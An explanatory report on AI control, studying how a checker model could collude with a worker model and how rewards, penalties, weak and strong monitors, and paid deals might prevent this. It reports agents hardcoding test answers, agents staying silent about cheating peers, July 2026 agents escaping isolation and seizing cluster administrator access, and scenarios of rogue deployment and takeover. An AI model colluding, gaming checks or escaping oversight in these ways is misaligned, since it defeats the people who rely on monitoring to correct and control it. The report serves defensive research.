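Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, proposed in 2025 to remove the checker's motive altogether. He and his colleagues described a system called Scientist AI, which would form theories to explain the data it sees and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would not try to bring about any outcome. It could guard a more dangerous AI by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking any action above a set threshold. In the shop, it might estimate the probability that a change gives outsiders access to the payment system, and block any change for which that probability exceeds one in ten thousand.

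A checker with no aims could not be bribed and would feel no sympathy for a worker facing shutdown, so a hostile worker could not collude with it and could only try to fool it. This would help the engineer a lot, because the checker would have no reason to behave well only when it recognised a test. Her tests on known flaws would again show how good it was at finding flaws of those kinds. The worker could still look for kinds of flaws that the checker missed.

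All this depends on the checker having no goals, and nobody can yet confirm that by examining a model's weights. Drexler recognised that even a model without goals can simulate agents that have them. A system that predicts text well can predict what a dishonest reviewer would write, so the engineer would need to ask how likely the code is to cause harm, not what a reviewer would say about it. The 2025 proposal was a research plan rather than a finished system. Most models on sale today have been trained further to complete tasks, which makes them more useful as checkers but also more goal-directed.

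### Rules with penalties

Designers can also make collusion unprofitable without changing the AIs' motives. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a market where two AI-run firms each decide how much of two products to make. The firms can collude by dividing the market, each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers scored every run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competition would produce.

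The experiment had three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, an ordinary computer program monitored the public market figures and imposed penalties that rose from a warning to fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit, and then to a temporary suspension. Firms that stopped dividing the market could gradually regain good standing.

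| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The enforced rules lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules didn't work by threat alone.

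Two things limit how much this proves. The program penalised firms for the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. The firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover it, while the written ban never changed. Some of the improvement may have come from these specific, repeated reminders rather than the fines.

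A written ban can also work. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the price fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, barely more than the product cost to make. The change was large, though they ran this test only five times. But in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, the ban worsened the same model's average score from 2.93 to 3.60. One possible explanation is that a seller told not to collude on price can simply charge less, while a firm that concentrates on one product may think it is just running its business sensibly.

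*Institutional AI*'s result has some support from a different game. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, AI agents shared a stock of fish, and a single greedy agent wiped it out within two or three rounds. Social pressure from the others didn't prevent this. When a majority vote could return the greedy agent's catch to the common pool, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. A majority vote protects the stock only while most voters are honest, so it would not work against a group of colluding copies.

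The program that enforced the market rules was not an AI, so the firms could not win it over. Anderson warns that an AI grader is a weaker safeguard. If bad behaviour still earns high rewards in training, the models come under pressure to hide it from the grader, or even to collude in hiding it.

The program could also see everything it needed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if

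*p* · *S* ≥ gain from colluding,

where *p* is the chance that the collusion leads to a penalty and *S* is the penalty's cost to the colluder. Firms that divide a market leave evidence in the public figures every round, so *p* can be high. A checker that stays silent about a planted flaw leaves only an approval that looks like any other. If one such approval in a hundred ever comes to light, the penalty has to cost the checker at least a hundred times what it stood to gain, and the engineer would first have to find something that an AI minds losing that much.

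## Rewarding an AI for reporting another

The engineer could reward a checker for reporting another AI, since a penalty can't deter a checker whose silence leaves no evidence. Economists have studied this kind of reward since the 1980s, in organisations where workers can bribe their supervisors.

### The price of silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, described an owner who employs a worker to make parts and an inspector to check a sample of them for faults. If the owner can see every payment inside the firm, she can pay the inspector a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the inspector finds faults. But if the worker can secretly pay the inspector, the two do best when the inspector under-reports faults and they share the gain. In Tirole's simplest case, where the owner never learns the true quality herself, the inspector is useless,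 so she shouldn't hire one.

The owner's position improves if the inspector can bring proof and she pays for it. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out the price for a regulator that supervises a monopoly. The regulator sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs, which it can hide but not fake. Bribing it is wasteful, because a secret payment may bring prosecution and a favour such as free entertainment is worth less to an official than its cost in cash. Suppose the firm has to spend 1 + *λ* for every 1 that the regulator receives. If hiding the proof is worth *G* to the firm, the regulator can receive at most *G*/(1 + *λ*), so it does better by reporting if the reward *R* satisfies

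*R* > *G*/(1 + *λ*).

For example, if hiding the proof is worth 100 and a secret payment loses 40 percent of its value on the way, the regulator can receive at most 60, so a reward of 61 is enough.

With more checkers, the engineer can offer a smaller reward. If any one of ten checkers could expose a flaw, the worker would have to bribe all ten out of the same 100. That leaves 6 for each, so the engineer need only offer 7. This works only if the colluders have to divide the gain, but a trick for passing a test, like the one OpenAI's agents were looking for, can benefit all of them at once.

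The engineer can also lower *G*. Laffont and Tirole found that organisations should respond to the threat of bribery by reducing what the briber stands to gain. In the shop, she could limit what the worker's code can reach, so that a hidden flaw is worth less.

The parties may also fail to agree on a bribe. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) analyses groups whose members can collude but each have private information. A checker that doesn't know whether leaving a flaw unreported is worth 10 or 100 to the worker might demand 50, and get nothing if it is worth only 10. Two copies of one model would probably find it easier to guess what the other would offer or accept.

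### The first to confess

Competition authorities offer cartels a similar incentive through leniency programmes. The first member to confess escapes punishment, and the others face heavy fines. Suppose staying in a cartel would earn a firm another 30, the fine is 100, and investigators have a 20 percent chance of discovering the cartel themselves. The expected fine is 20, so the firm gains 10 on average by staying. If it thinks there is also a 30 percent chance that its partner will confess first, its chance of being fined rises to 44 percent. It now loses 14 on average by staying, so it has reason to confess quickly.

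A 2009 study by the economist Nathan Miller found that discoveries of American cartels rose after the government strengthened its leniency programme in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. This pattern would be expected if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden. In a laboratory experiment published in 2012, Maria Bigoni and colleagues could observe every cartel. They found that leniency deterred some cartels from forming but made those that did form more stable. When the experimenters also paid participants for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

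*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a leniency programme for AI agents. The first agent to report and hand over its records would get immunity, and later ones would get less. The programme relies on each agent fearing that another will confess first, but copies of the same AI may have little reason to fear this. If twenty copies decide alike, either all of them confess or none does, and a reward for the first is worth on average only a twentieth of its full value to each copy. An engineer dealing with copies would do better to promise the full reward to every copy that reports before she discovers the collusion herself.

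An agent might also stay silent to avoid retaliation from the others. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes anonymous reports that use ring signatures, a cryptographic way to prove that a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. The system pays the reward to an anonymous address after verifying the collusion. This could protect one agent among many, but it would not hide who reported a worker that has only one checker.

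### What an AI could be offered

These terms are hard to quantify for an AI. A worker usually has no money to offer its checker. It might promise a later favour, but a checker that starts afresh for every review couldn't collect it. Tirole argued that, among people, long relationships help colluders keep their bargains, and that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. Where the two models have different aims and never meet again, even a small reward may be enough to get the checker to report the worker.

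If the worker and the checker share an aim, the worker doesn't need to bribe the checker. A checker that values the flaw's survival at 100 for its own sake will report the flaw only for a reward of more than 100. A developer could accidentally create this problem by training both on a shared score, because the checker would then gain whenever the worker did.

*Making deals with early schemers*, published by Redwood Research in June 2025, is the fullest proposal for paying AIs. A schemer is a hostile AI that conceals its aims, and an early one is too weak to have much chance of taking over. Some things it might want are cheap to provide, such as its own well-being or better treatment of animals. The AI might agree to stop sabotaging safety research or to reveal the signals its copies use to collude. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's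 interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people could establish, perhaps years later, whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests making such an offer to a schemer that its developer no longer trusts with work and has already withdrawn from use. The model could go through its past work and show the developer where its instances had secretly colluded. It might accept a fairly modest reward, since it would have no other good way to pursue its aims.

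A misaligned AI could instead hope that a more powerful successor will reward it for helping now. Redwood Research thinks humans can make a better offer because they already exist and can negotiate openly, while the successor can't yet promise anything. For the AI to get its reward, the successor would also have to be misaligned, defeat the humans, and then decide that an obsolete model deserved one.

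The AI also has to believe that humans will pay. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out how vulnerable an AI is to deception, because people have so much control over what it knows. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and an offer of payment could easily be one more test. If the checker thinks it will receive the reward with probability *b*, the condition becomes

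*bR* > *G*/(1 + *λ*).

With *b* = 0.25, the reward in the example has to exceed 240 instead of 60. Raising the offer may not work for long, since a very generous promise is harder to believe.

Companies may not be able to keep their promises to AIs. One reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* objected that no company can guarantee what will happen to its old models in the distant future, and that making such promises could damage the credibility of human promises generally. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that neither a company nor a research group has the authority to commit humanity's future resources. It recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon. Rewarding a checker for pointing out a hidden flaw is a good example, because the engineer can verify the flaw and give the reward the same day.

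### Contracts and property for AIs

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein propose making human promises to AIs legally enforceable. They argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do. Their argument is based on human safety, not the AIs' welfare. An AI with these rights could sue the engineer if she refused to pay for its report, provided the courts remained honest and in control.

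Salib and Goldstein's main argument concerns war. In their models, humans and misaligned AIs of roughly human ability start out in a prisoner's dilemma, with each side tempted to disable the other. A right not to be harmed would change little, but trade would change more because each side would lose future income by attacking. Suppose an AI could seize something worth 60, while peaceful trade brings it 5 a year. If it values each year's income at 95 percent of the previous year's, the trade is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, so it should keep the peace. At 90 percent, the trade is worth only 50, so it should attack.

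People and an AI could keep trading even if the AI were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that has the goal of finding prime numbers and a limited supply of chips. It could use a chip to run a robot that maintains its servers, but it would rather use the chip to find primes and have people do the maintenance. In exchange, it might give them a vaccine that took it little effort to design.

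A commenter objected that developers can create new AI workers as needed, so people would soon have nothing left to sell and AIs would own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that trade should remain worthwhile for longer than most people assume, but they accepted that it might end. If trade ended, the AIs would be richer than before and would have much less reason to respect human property.

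These rights would take years to establish, and the engineer can't wait for them. In the meantime, Redwood's foundation could sign contracts on an AI's behalf, although Redwood expects it would be hard to legally bind the trustees.

### When an AI could take the reward for itself

Yudkowsky and Soares object that AIs strong enough to seize the resources offered as a reward have no need to earn a share of them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that elaborate schemes for having AIs inform on one another mainly make it harder to see where the plan fails.

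Redwood Research largely agrees about very powerful AIs and limits its proposal to those with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Suppose an AI can try to take everything or accept a certain share. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, a 1 percent chance of everything is worth a 1 percent share, which is an enormous amount. If it instead values a share *s* at √*s*, a 0.01 percent share is enough. At a 50 percent chance of success, the shares needed rise to 50 percent and 25 percent. So deals require the smallest share with AIs that are weak and that care less about each extra unit of resources.

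Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying misaligned AIs for their ordinary work as well, and letting them spend the money as they like after some vetting. An AI with no income loses little by rebelling, since its developer would modify it or shut it down anyway if it openly pursued its own aims. Savings would give it something to lose. The engineer could also penalize a checker that stayed silent by confiscating its earnings.

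The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares depends on a long enough period between AIs too weak to need paying and AIs too strong to accept payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if progress is very fast, this period may be too short for deals to be useful. The objection is therefore much stronger against a plan to keep increasingly capable AIs honest by paying them than against a reward for reporting a flaw in refund code.

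### A hundred false reports for each true one

Rewards can also produce false accusations. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves real collusion, and the checker wrongly reports 1 percent of honest runs. In 10,000 runs, the engineer gets about 100 false reports and at most one true one. If each report takes an hour to investigate, she spends about 100 hours for every real case. Rewarding reports would probably increase the number of false ones.

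*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) gives the example of a police officer who catches drivers running red lights. A reward for each conviction makes him less likely to take a bribe, but it may also lead him to accuse drivers who stopped, or threaten to unless they pay him. A drunk driver's blood sample is different because the officer can ignore it but can't easily fabricate one alone.

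The engineer should therefore reward only evidence she can test, such as a line of code and an input that makes it do harm, rather than a mere claim that the worker seemed to be sending signals. This won't expose every kind of collusion, but it removes most of the incentive to invent cases.

A checker could still fabricate convincing evidence with the worker's help. Khalil and colleagues note that a police officer and a driver can swap a blood sample much more easily together than either could alone. In the shop, the worker could plant an obvious flaw for the checker to report, and they could share the reward. If the checker passed on its whole reward of 61 and 40 percent was lost in the transfer, the worker would receive about 37. The scheme fails if the worker's penalty for getting caught is larger than that. If the worker and checker were copies with the same aims, they wouldn't need to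 transfer anything, so the penalty would have to exceed the whole reward.

The engineer could also fine the checker for reports that prove false. If a true report earns *R* and a false one costs *F*, a checker that is right with probability *q* gains by reporting only when *qR* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which means

*q* > *F*/(*R* + *F*).

If the fine for a false report equals the reward, the checker stays silent unless it is more than 50 percent sure. A fine nine times the reward raises this threshold to 90 percent. The larger fine saves the engineer time, but it would silence an honest checker that was 60 percent sure of a hidden way into the payment system, even though the engineer would want that report.

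Khalil and colleagues find that when evidence is easy to fake, it can be best to tolerate some bribery but never extortion. A bribe at least costs the wrongdoer something, while extortion takes from people who behaved well and so weakens the incentive to be honest. Their model concerns a worker who may be lazy, and an employer can survive some laziness. The engineer can't be as tolerant of bribery if a single flaw could expose every customer's payment details. But their warning about false accusations applies especially to her, because if she withdraws every copy of a worker after one report, a hostile checker could use a convincing lie to get rid of an honest model.

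### Whether models report each other unpaid

A reward may be unnecessary if a checker would report anyway. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested seven models on programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one task, the instructions asked for a correct leap-year calculator, but one test wrongly required 1900 to count as a leap year. In each team, three agents running the same model shared a chat with a scripted teammate. In a third of the 420 teams, the teammate said that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code, and that everyone did this.

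Each agent ended by submitting a report, where it could easily mention the confession. The instructions didn't ask for this or offer a reward for it. The two Claude models usually reported the teammate, while the other five did so between 0 and 20 percent of the time. Since all seven had the same opportunity and no reward, the difference presumably comes from how developers trained them. An engineer could run a test like this before choosing a checker.

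Many of the agents also had a reason to keep quiet, because they were cheating too. About 63 percent cheated when the teammate said nothing, 66 percent after it confessed, and 56 percent when it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. When agents were told that a human auditor read the chat, they broke the rule against discussing their tasks about twice as often.

Training models to work as a group may make them less likely to report. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run small organisations in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. The members are all copies of this model and receive the same reward for the group's result. In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to do harm themselves. None joined a cyberattack, and at every stage of training at least 99 percent of the engineers refused to sign a falsified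 safety report. But in two of the three scenarios, the agents reported to humans less and less as training went on. In the third, reporting fell and then recovered.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because the training never rewarded it, though their experiments didn't test this explanation. They plan to try rewarding reports. A reward in training changes the model's weights directly, so the model doesn't have to believe a promise. But if the developer rewarded reports without checking them, the model could learn to make false ones.

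An agent may also stay silent for simpler reasons. It may think that reporting isn't part of its task, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or it may see no easy way to report. An engineer can deal with both problems much more easily than she can change a model's aims. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes instructions that tell agents, when the system asks them to help supervise others, to document any violation and report it through the proper channel. She could give her checker a similar instruction and a button that alerts a person. She could then occasionally plant a confession in the worker's messages and count how often the checker presses the button. A hostile checker that recognised the test might still report only the planted confessions.

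## What changes when the AIs are more capable than their designers

Today the engineer can follow most of what her models do. She knows roughly what can go wrong in refund code, she can read a flagged passage and judge it, and she can offer a checker things it couldn't take for itself. All of this gets harder as the models improve.

### Which safeguards weaken

Some safeguards don't depend on predicting what a hostile worker will try. A daily limit on refunds, for example, works against any method as long as the worker can't change the limit. But most safeguards work only if someone thought of the attack in advance, and a worker that is better than its designers at finding weaknesses will think of attacks they missed.

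Recent models have become much better at this. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks and, on 1 December, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the July attack for the investigators, never beat it. The institute had not deliberately left a way in, so the successful models found routes it hadn't planned.

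According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The models had advantages that an attacker might lack: the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The institute had also told them to break in, so the result is evidence of skill, not hostility. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

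Isolation weakens as AIs become more capable, because most useful work requires some connection to the outside and a more capable AI can do more with the same connection. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to isolate them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, citing OpenAI's report, says that between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that under current systems AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and reports researchers' view that better security alone won't solve this. A computer with no connections is still hard to escape from. The shop's checker could run on a nearly isolated computer, but an agent that has to install software or search the internet could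 not.

Rewards from humans also become less effective, because an AI that could probably seize what it wants will ask for a large share of it in return for not seizing it.

These changes compound one another. In the earlier calculation of repeated attempts, a worker that succeeded on 1 percent of attempts and was caught on 50 percent had about a 2 percent chance of getting a flaw through before being caught. If greater skill raises the success rate to 5 percent and lowers the catch rate to 10 percent, that chance rises to a third.

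### A weak checker or a strong one

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out a difficulty with using smarter monitors to check more capable AIs. A monitor has to be smart enough to understand every trick those AIs might use, yet dumb enough that nobody need worry about it betraying people itself.

An older, smaller model is easier to trust because it probably lacks the skill to plan a deception or coordinate one with a stronger worker, but it is also easier to fool. The newest model can understand the worker's code, but it might be hostile for the same reasons the worker might be.

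Some invented figures show what the engineer is trading. Suppose the weak checker catches half of all planted flaws when it is honest, and has a 1 percent chance of colluding with the worker. The strong one catches 90 percent when it is honest, and has a 30 percent chance of colluding. If a checker colludes with probability *k* and otherwise catches each flaw with probability *h*, its chance of catching the worker at least once in *n* attempts is

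(1 − *k*)(1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*).

| Checker | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 63% | 69% | 70% |
| Weak | 50% | 74% | 96% |
| Weak, with a worker so capable that it catches only 5% of flaws | 5% | 10% | 22% |

The strong checker is better if the worker makes only one attempt. From the second attempt onwards the weak checker is better, because it gets another chance to catch the worker each time, while a colluding checker stays silent on every attempt. This advantage disappears once the worker is far more capable than the weak checker (last row). Even that row overstates the weak checker's chances, because it assumes that each attempt gives the checker a fresh chance. A worker that had found a kind of flaw the weak checker never sees could use it every time.

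The engineer could run both checkers and stop the code if either flags a problem. This helps while the weak checker can still follow most of the work. Once it can't, she has only the protection in the last row if the strong checker colludes.

The investigation of the July attack used a checker about as capable as the agents it studied. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that nobody has good approaches for overseeing swarms of AIs. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an analysing agent that suggested another had been too hard on one of the attackers, partly because the attacker had what the investigators summarised as "approval from the board", meaning the agents' own unauthorised message board. Albergotti concludes that using AI to monitor AI currently falls short. His headline goes too far, given how much the same analysis uncovered, but the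 checker evidently understood the agents' code much better than it judged their conduct.

Human review doesn't remove the problem. Ajeya Cotra told the career advice group 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AIs for safety work as the AIs improve. She said that progress slows down if people check everything, but that checking less may give the AIs the power to take over.

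### Using the time before stronger AIs arrive

Many people who work on these designs, in a field called AI control, expect the designs to fail eventually. In the discussion of *The case against AI control research* (Wentworth, 2025), advocates of control accept that it works only while the most capable AIs are fairly close in ability to the people and weaker AIs watching them. For AIs far beyond human level, they think safety has to come from something else, most likely alignment.

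Control could still make the years before that point safer and more productive. One advocate hopes to use that time to build trustworthy AIs that are short of superintelligent but good enough at safety research to replace human researchers. Those AIs would then work on aligning stronger ones. The plan requires some way to tell whether an AI is trustworthy.

When Yudkowsky asked what fairly weak AIs could achieve before somebody built stronger ones, Drexler answered that they could help build defences first. Defenders who start early can gather as many resources as they like and limit what later adversaries can get. He described this as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor", after which stronger AIs could plan whatever they wanted with little effect. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he suggests simulated war games in which some highly capable AIs look for ways to attack and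 others look for ways to stop them.

Another participant agreed that such AIs could do enough, but doubted that anyone would have them in time. Building specialised systems for the job might take a hundred times the resources needed to train a single general one, so less careful developers would finish first.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that AIs would have the most reason to collude just as such work neared success, and that warning applies here too. They add that people would have to get such a scheme right on the first try, with no chance to learn from failure.

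Their argument is strongest against a project that depends on a single decisive final step. Defences can be built up gradually, since a repaired program or a better-protected power grid is useful immediately, and no single repair would give a hostile AI enough reason to revolt. The AI might still see where a long series of repairs was leading. Drexler's condition that the AIs be kept ignorant might prevent this, though an AI that had read widely about AI safety could perhaps guess the plan.

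A more practical objection is that developers can use any time they gain to build stronger AIs. If control makes it safe to employ a possibly hostile AI as a researcher, a company can set it to work on its next model as easily as on safety. Critics in the discussion of Wentworth's post argued that control therefore needs to be combined with a pause in AI development. One of the advocates replied that the objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that they had never proposed control as a complete plan. Another reader worried that control might prevent the small disasters that would persuade people to slow down.

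### Convincing research that is wrong

The researcher John Wentworth thinks the approach is aimed at the smaller danger. He divides the future into a first stage, in which companies have AIs of roughly human ability that transform research but are much weaker than superintelligence, and a second stage, in which they have superintelligence. Many researchers put the chance that a first-stage AI successfully schemes against people at 2 to 20 percent, and Wentworth finds that range sensible. But he thinks most of the risk of catastrophe comes from the second stage, and that the first matters mainly because a way of aligning superintelligence has to be found during it.

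The failure Wentworth considers most typical involves no scheming. A company asks its new AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces what he calls slop, which is work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. The company's researchers can't test it properly without building the superintelligence, and they have no experience with the problem to help them judge it. They go ahead, believing they have a solution, and find out too late that they don't.

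One reader objected that people would notice a sloppy AI, since they could also test it on problems with checkable answers. Wentworth replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs on such problems and still produce slop about alignment. When answers are hard to check, the people who grade an AI's work have predictable biases, and training rewards answers that appeal to those biases. He noted that AI was already most impressive in programming and mathematics competitions, where answers are easiest to check.

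In this report's terms, Wentworth is describing a malfunction combined with correlated error. A second model would let the bad research through without colluding if it accepted the same arguments, and the project would then fail even if every measure against collusion worked perfectly. Training that rewards both models for output that similar graders prefer makes this shared error more likely.

The argument is much weaker for the online shop, because the engineer can run the refund code, compare the payments with the orders and fix any errors. The argument is strongest for the work that the buying-time plan depends on.

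Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading advocate of control, called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he did not accept that control deserved less than about a fifth of safety research effort. He thought that stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile, and that the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted to ignore the danger. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found they disagreed about how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had never argued it out.

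Another commenter assumed that people have a 90 percent chance of surviving the first stage and a 1 percent chance of surviving the second, which makes their overall chance 0.9 percent. The commenter also assumed that each billion dollars spent on control multiplies the odds of surviving the first stage by about 2.7, and that each billion spent on aligning superintelligence does the same for the second. Under these assumptions, the first billion raises the overall chance to 2.4 percent if it goes to alignment, but only to 0.96 percent if it goes to control. Control becomes an equally good use of money after alignment has received nearly 7 billion. The model therefore supports Wentworth's priorities at first, and supports the commenter's conclusion that both deserve billions only if the budget is large. All the figures are guesses, and a higher risk of early scheming would justify spending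 on control sooner.

Reducing slop might not gain time either. *Anti-slop interventions*, a follow-up from February 2025, argues that AIs that produce less slop would help everybody make fewer mistakes. A commenter replied that more powerful AI does this anyway, if it is aligned. A company could also use a more reliable research assistant to reach superintelligence faster.

### How much time there may be

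Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, thinks there may be very little. Two days after the official report, she gave her personal reading in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", with the AI company taken over first. The earlier cases typically involved one agent altering a test or finding an answer file, while this one involved more than a thousand agents in long joint projects.

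Cotra expects that by the end of February 2027, six months after her post, the most capable agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside a company without its permission. She does not predict a takeover by that date, but she fears that the agents might then draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control how it built its next models. Governments might by then depend on those models too. Cotra also doubts that people will get another warning as clear as the one in July, because those agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and could have hidden from humans better if they had tried.

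Her "50 percent" is an impression rather than a measurement, and there is no agreed scale for it. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a group seeking lasting control of a company would need a more durable aim. On the other hand, the investigators studied activity only up to 13 July, so their evidence doesn't cover the later break-in to OpenAI's research cluster.

Some people drew calmer conclusions. *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026) appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in July, before Cotra's post. It listed one reason to worry more, that the incident came sooner and was more dramatic than expected. It also listed two reasons to worry less, that the cyber-defence seemed to have worked and that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. It did not say whether people should be more or less worried overall. The two reassuring points are about this attack, while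 Cotra is mainly concerned with what a more capable group might do.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) place their view between those of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say the safety community treats the incidents largely as an alignment crisis that will deepen as agents learn to reason covertly. The dispute matters to designers because, if the incidents were mostly security failures, better isolation and monitoring should prevent most repeats. If they were mostly alignment failures, the same measures would help only until the agents could get around them.

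### What each camp would do

Nearly every side supports better alignment. Shlegeris and his colleagues want it alongside control, and Drexler calls further progress extraordinarily important because aligned AIs are more useful, including for defence. But after the investigators' report on the July attack came out in late August, Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that no company had a robust solution to the problems facing the industry, Platformer reported.

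Drexler would also avoid building a superintelligent agent. He argues that an organisation of separate systems can do the work without combining their intelligence in a single entity with its own aims. He thinks even a perfectly aligned AI would not be enough for safety, since careless or malicious people could still build a dangerous one, so he puts great emphasis on defence. His approach is weakest commercially, because customers want AIs that finish whole jobs on their own.

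Others want to slow development. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, fears that AIs are both better than people at coordinating and much faster. Some investors criticized the talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that suit them, or as a threat to open-source AI. A slowdown would give checkers time to catch up with workers, but only if it held back the strongest models and not the research on checking them.

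Drexler warns against justifying restrictions with the claim, which he thinks is false, that advanced AI can't be used safely without a breakthrough in alignment. He draws a comparison with anti-nuclear campaigners, who some argue exaggerated the dangers of radiation. They failed to stop the arms race but helped hold back safer reactors.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject all plans that involve building superhuman AI with anything like present methods. They think that setting AIs against each other, when nobody knows how to make even one want good things for people, sounds "pretty crazy on its face" and is no better in the details. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes of agents within OpenAI to May, and complain that the company admitted to them only at the end of July, and then not fully. If they are right about the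 dates, OpenAI had two months of warning signs but did not stop the agents before they attacked outsiders. Not building such AIs would avoid the problem of a checker that can't keep up with them, but every country and company able to build one would have to hold back, including those that think they could control it.
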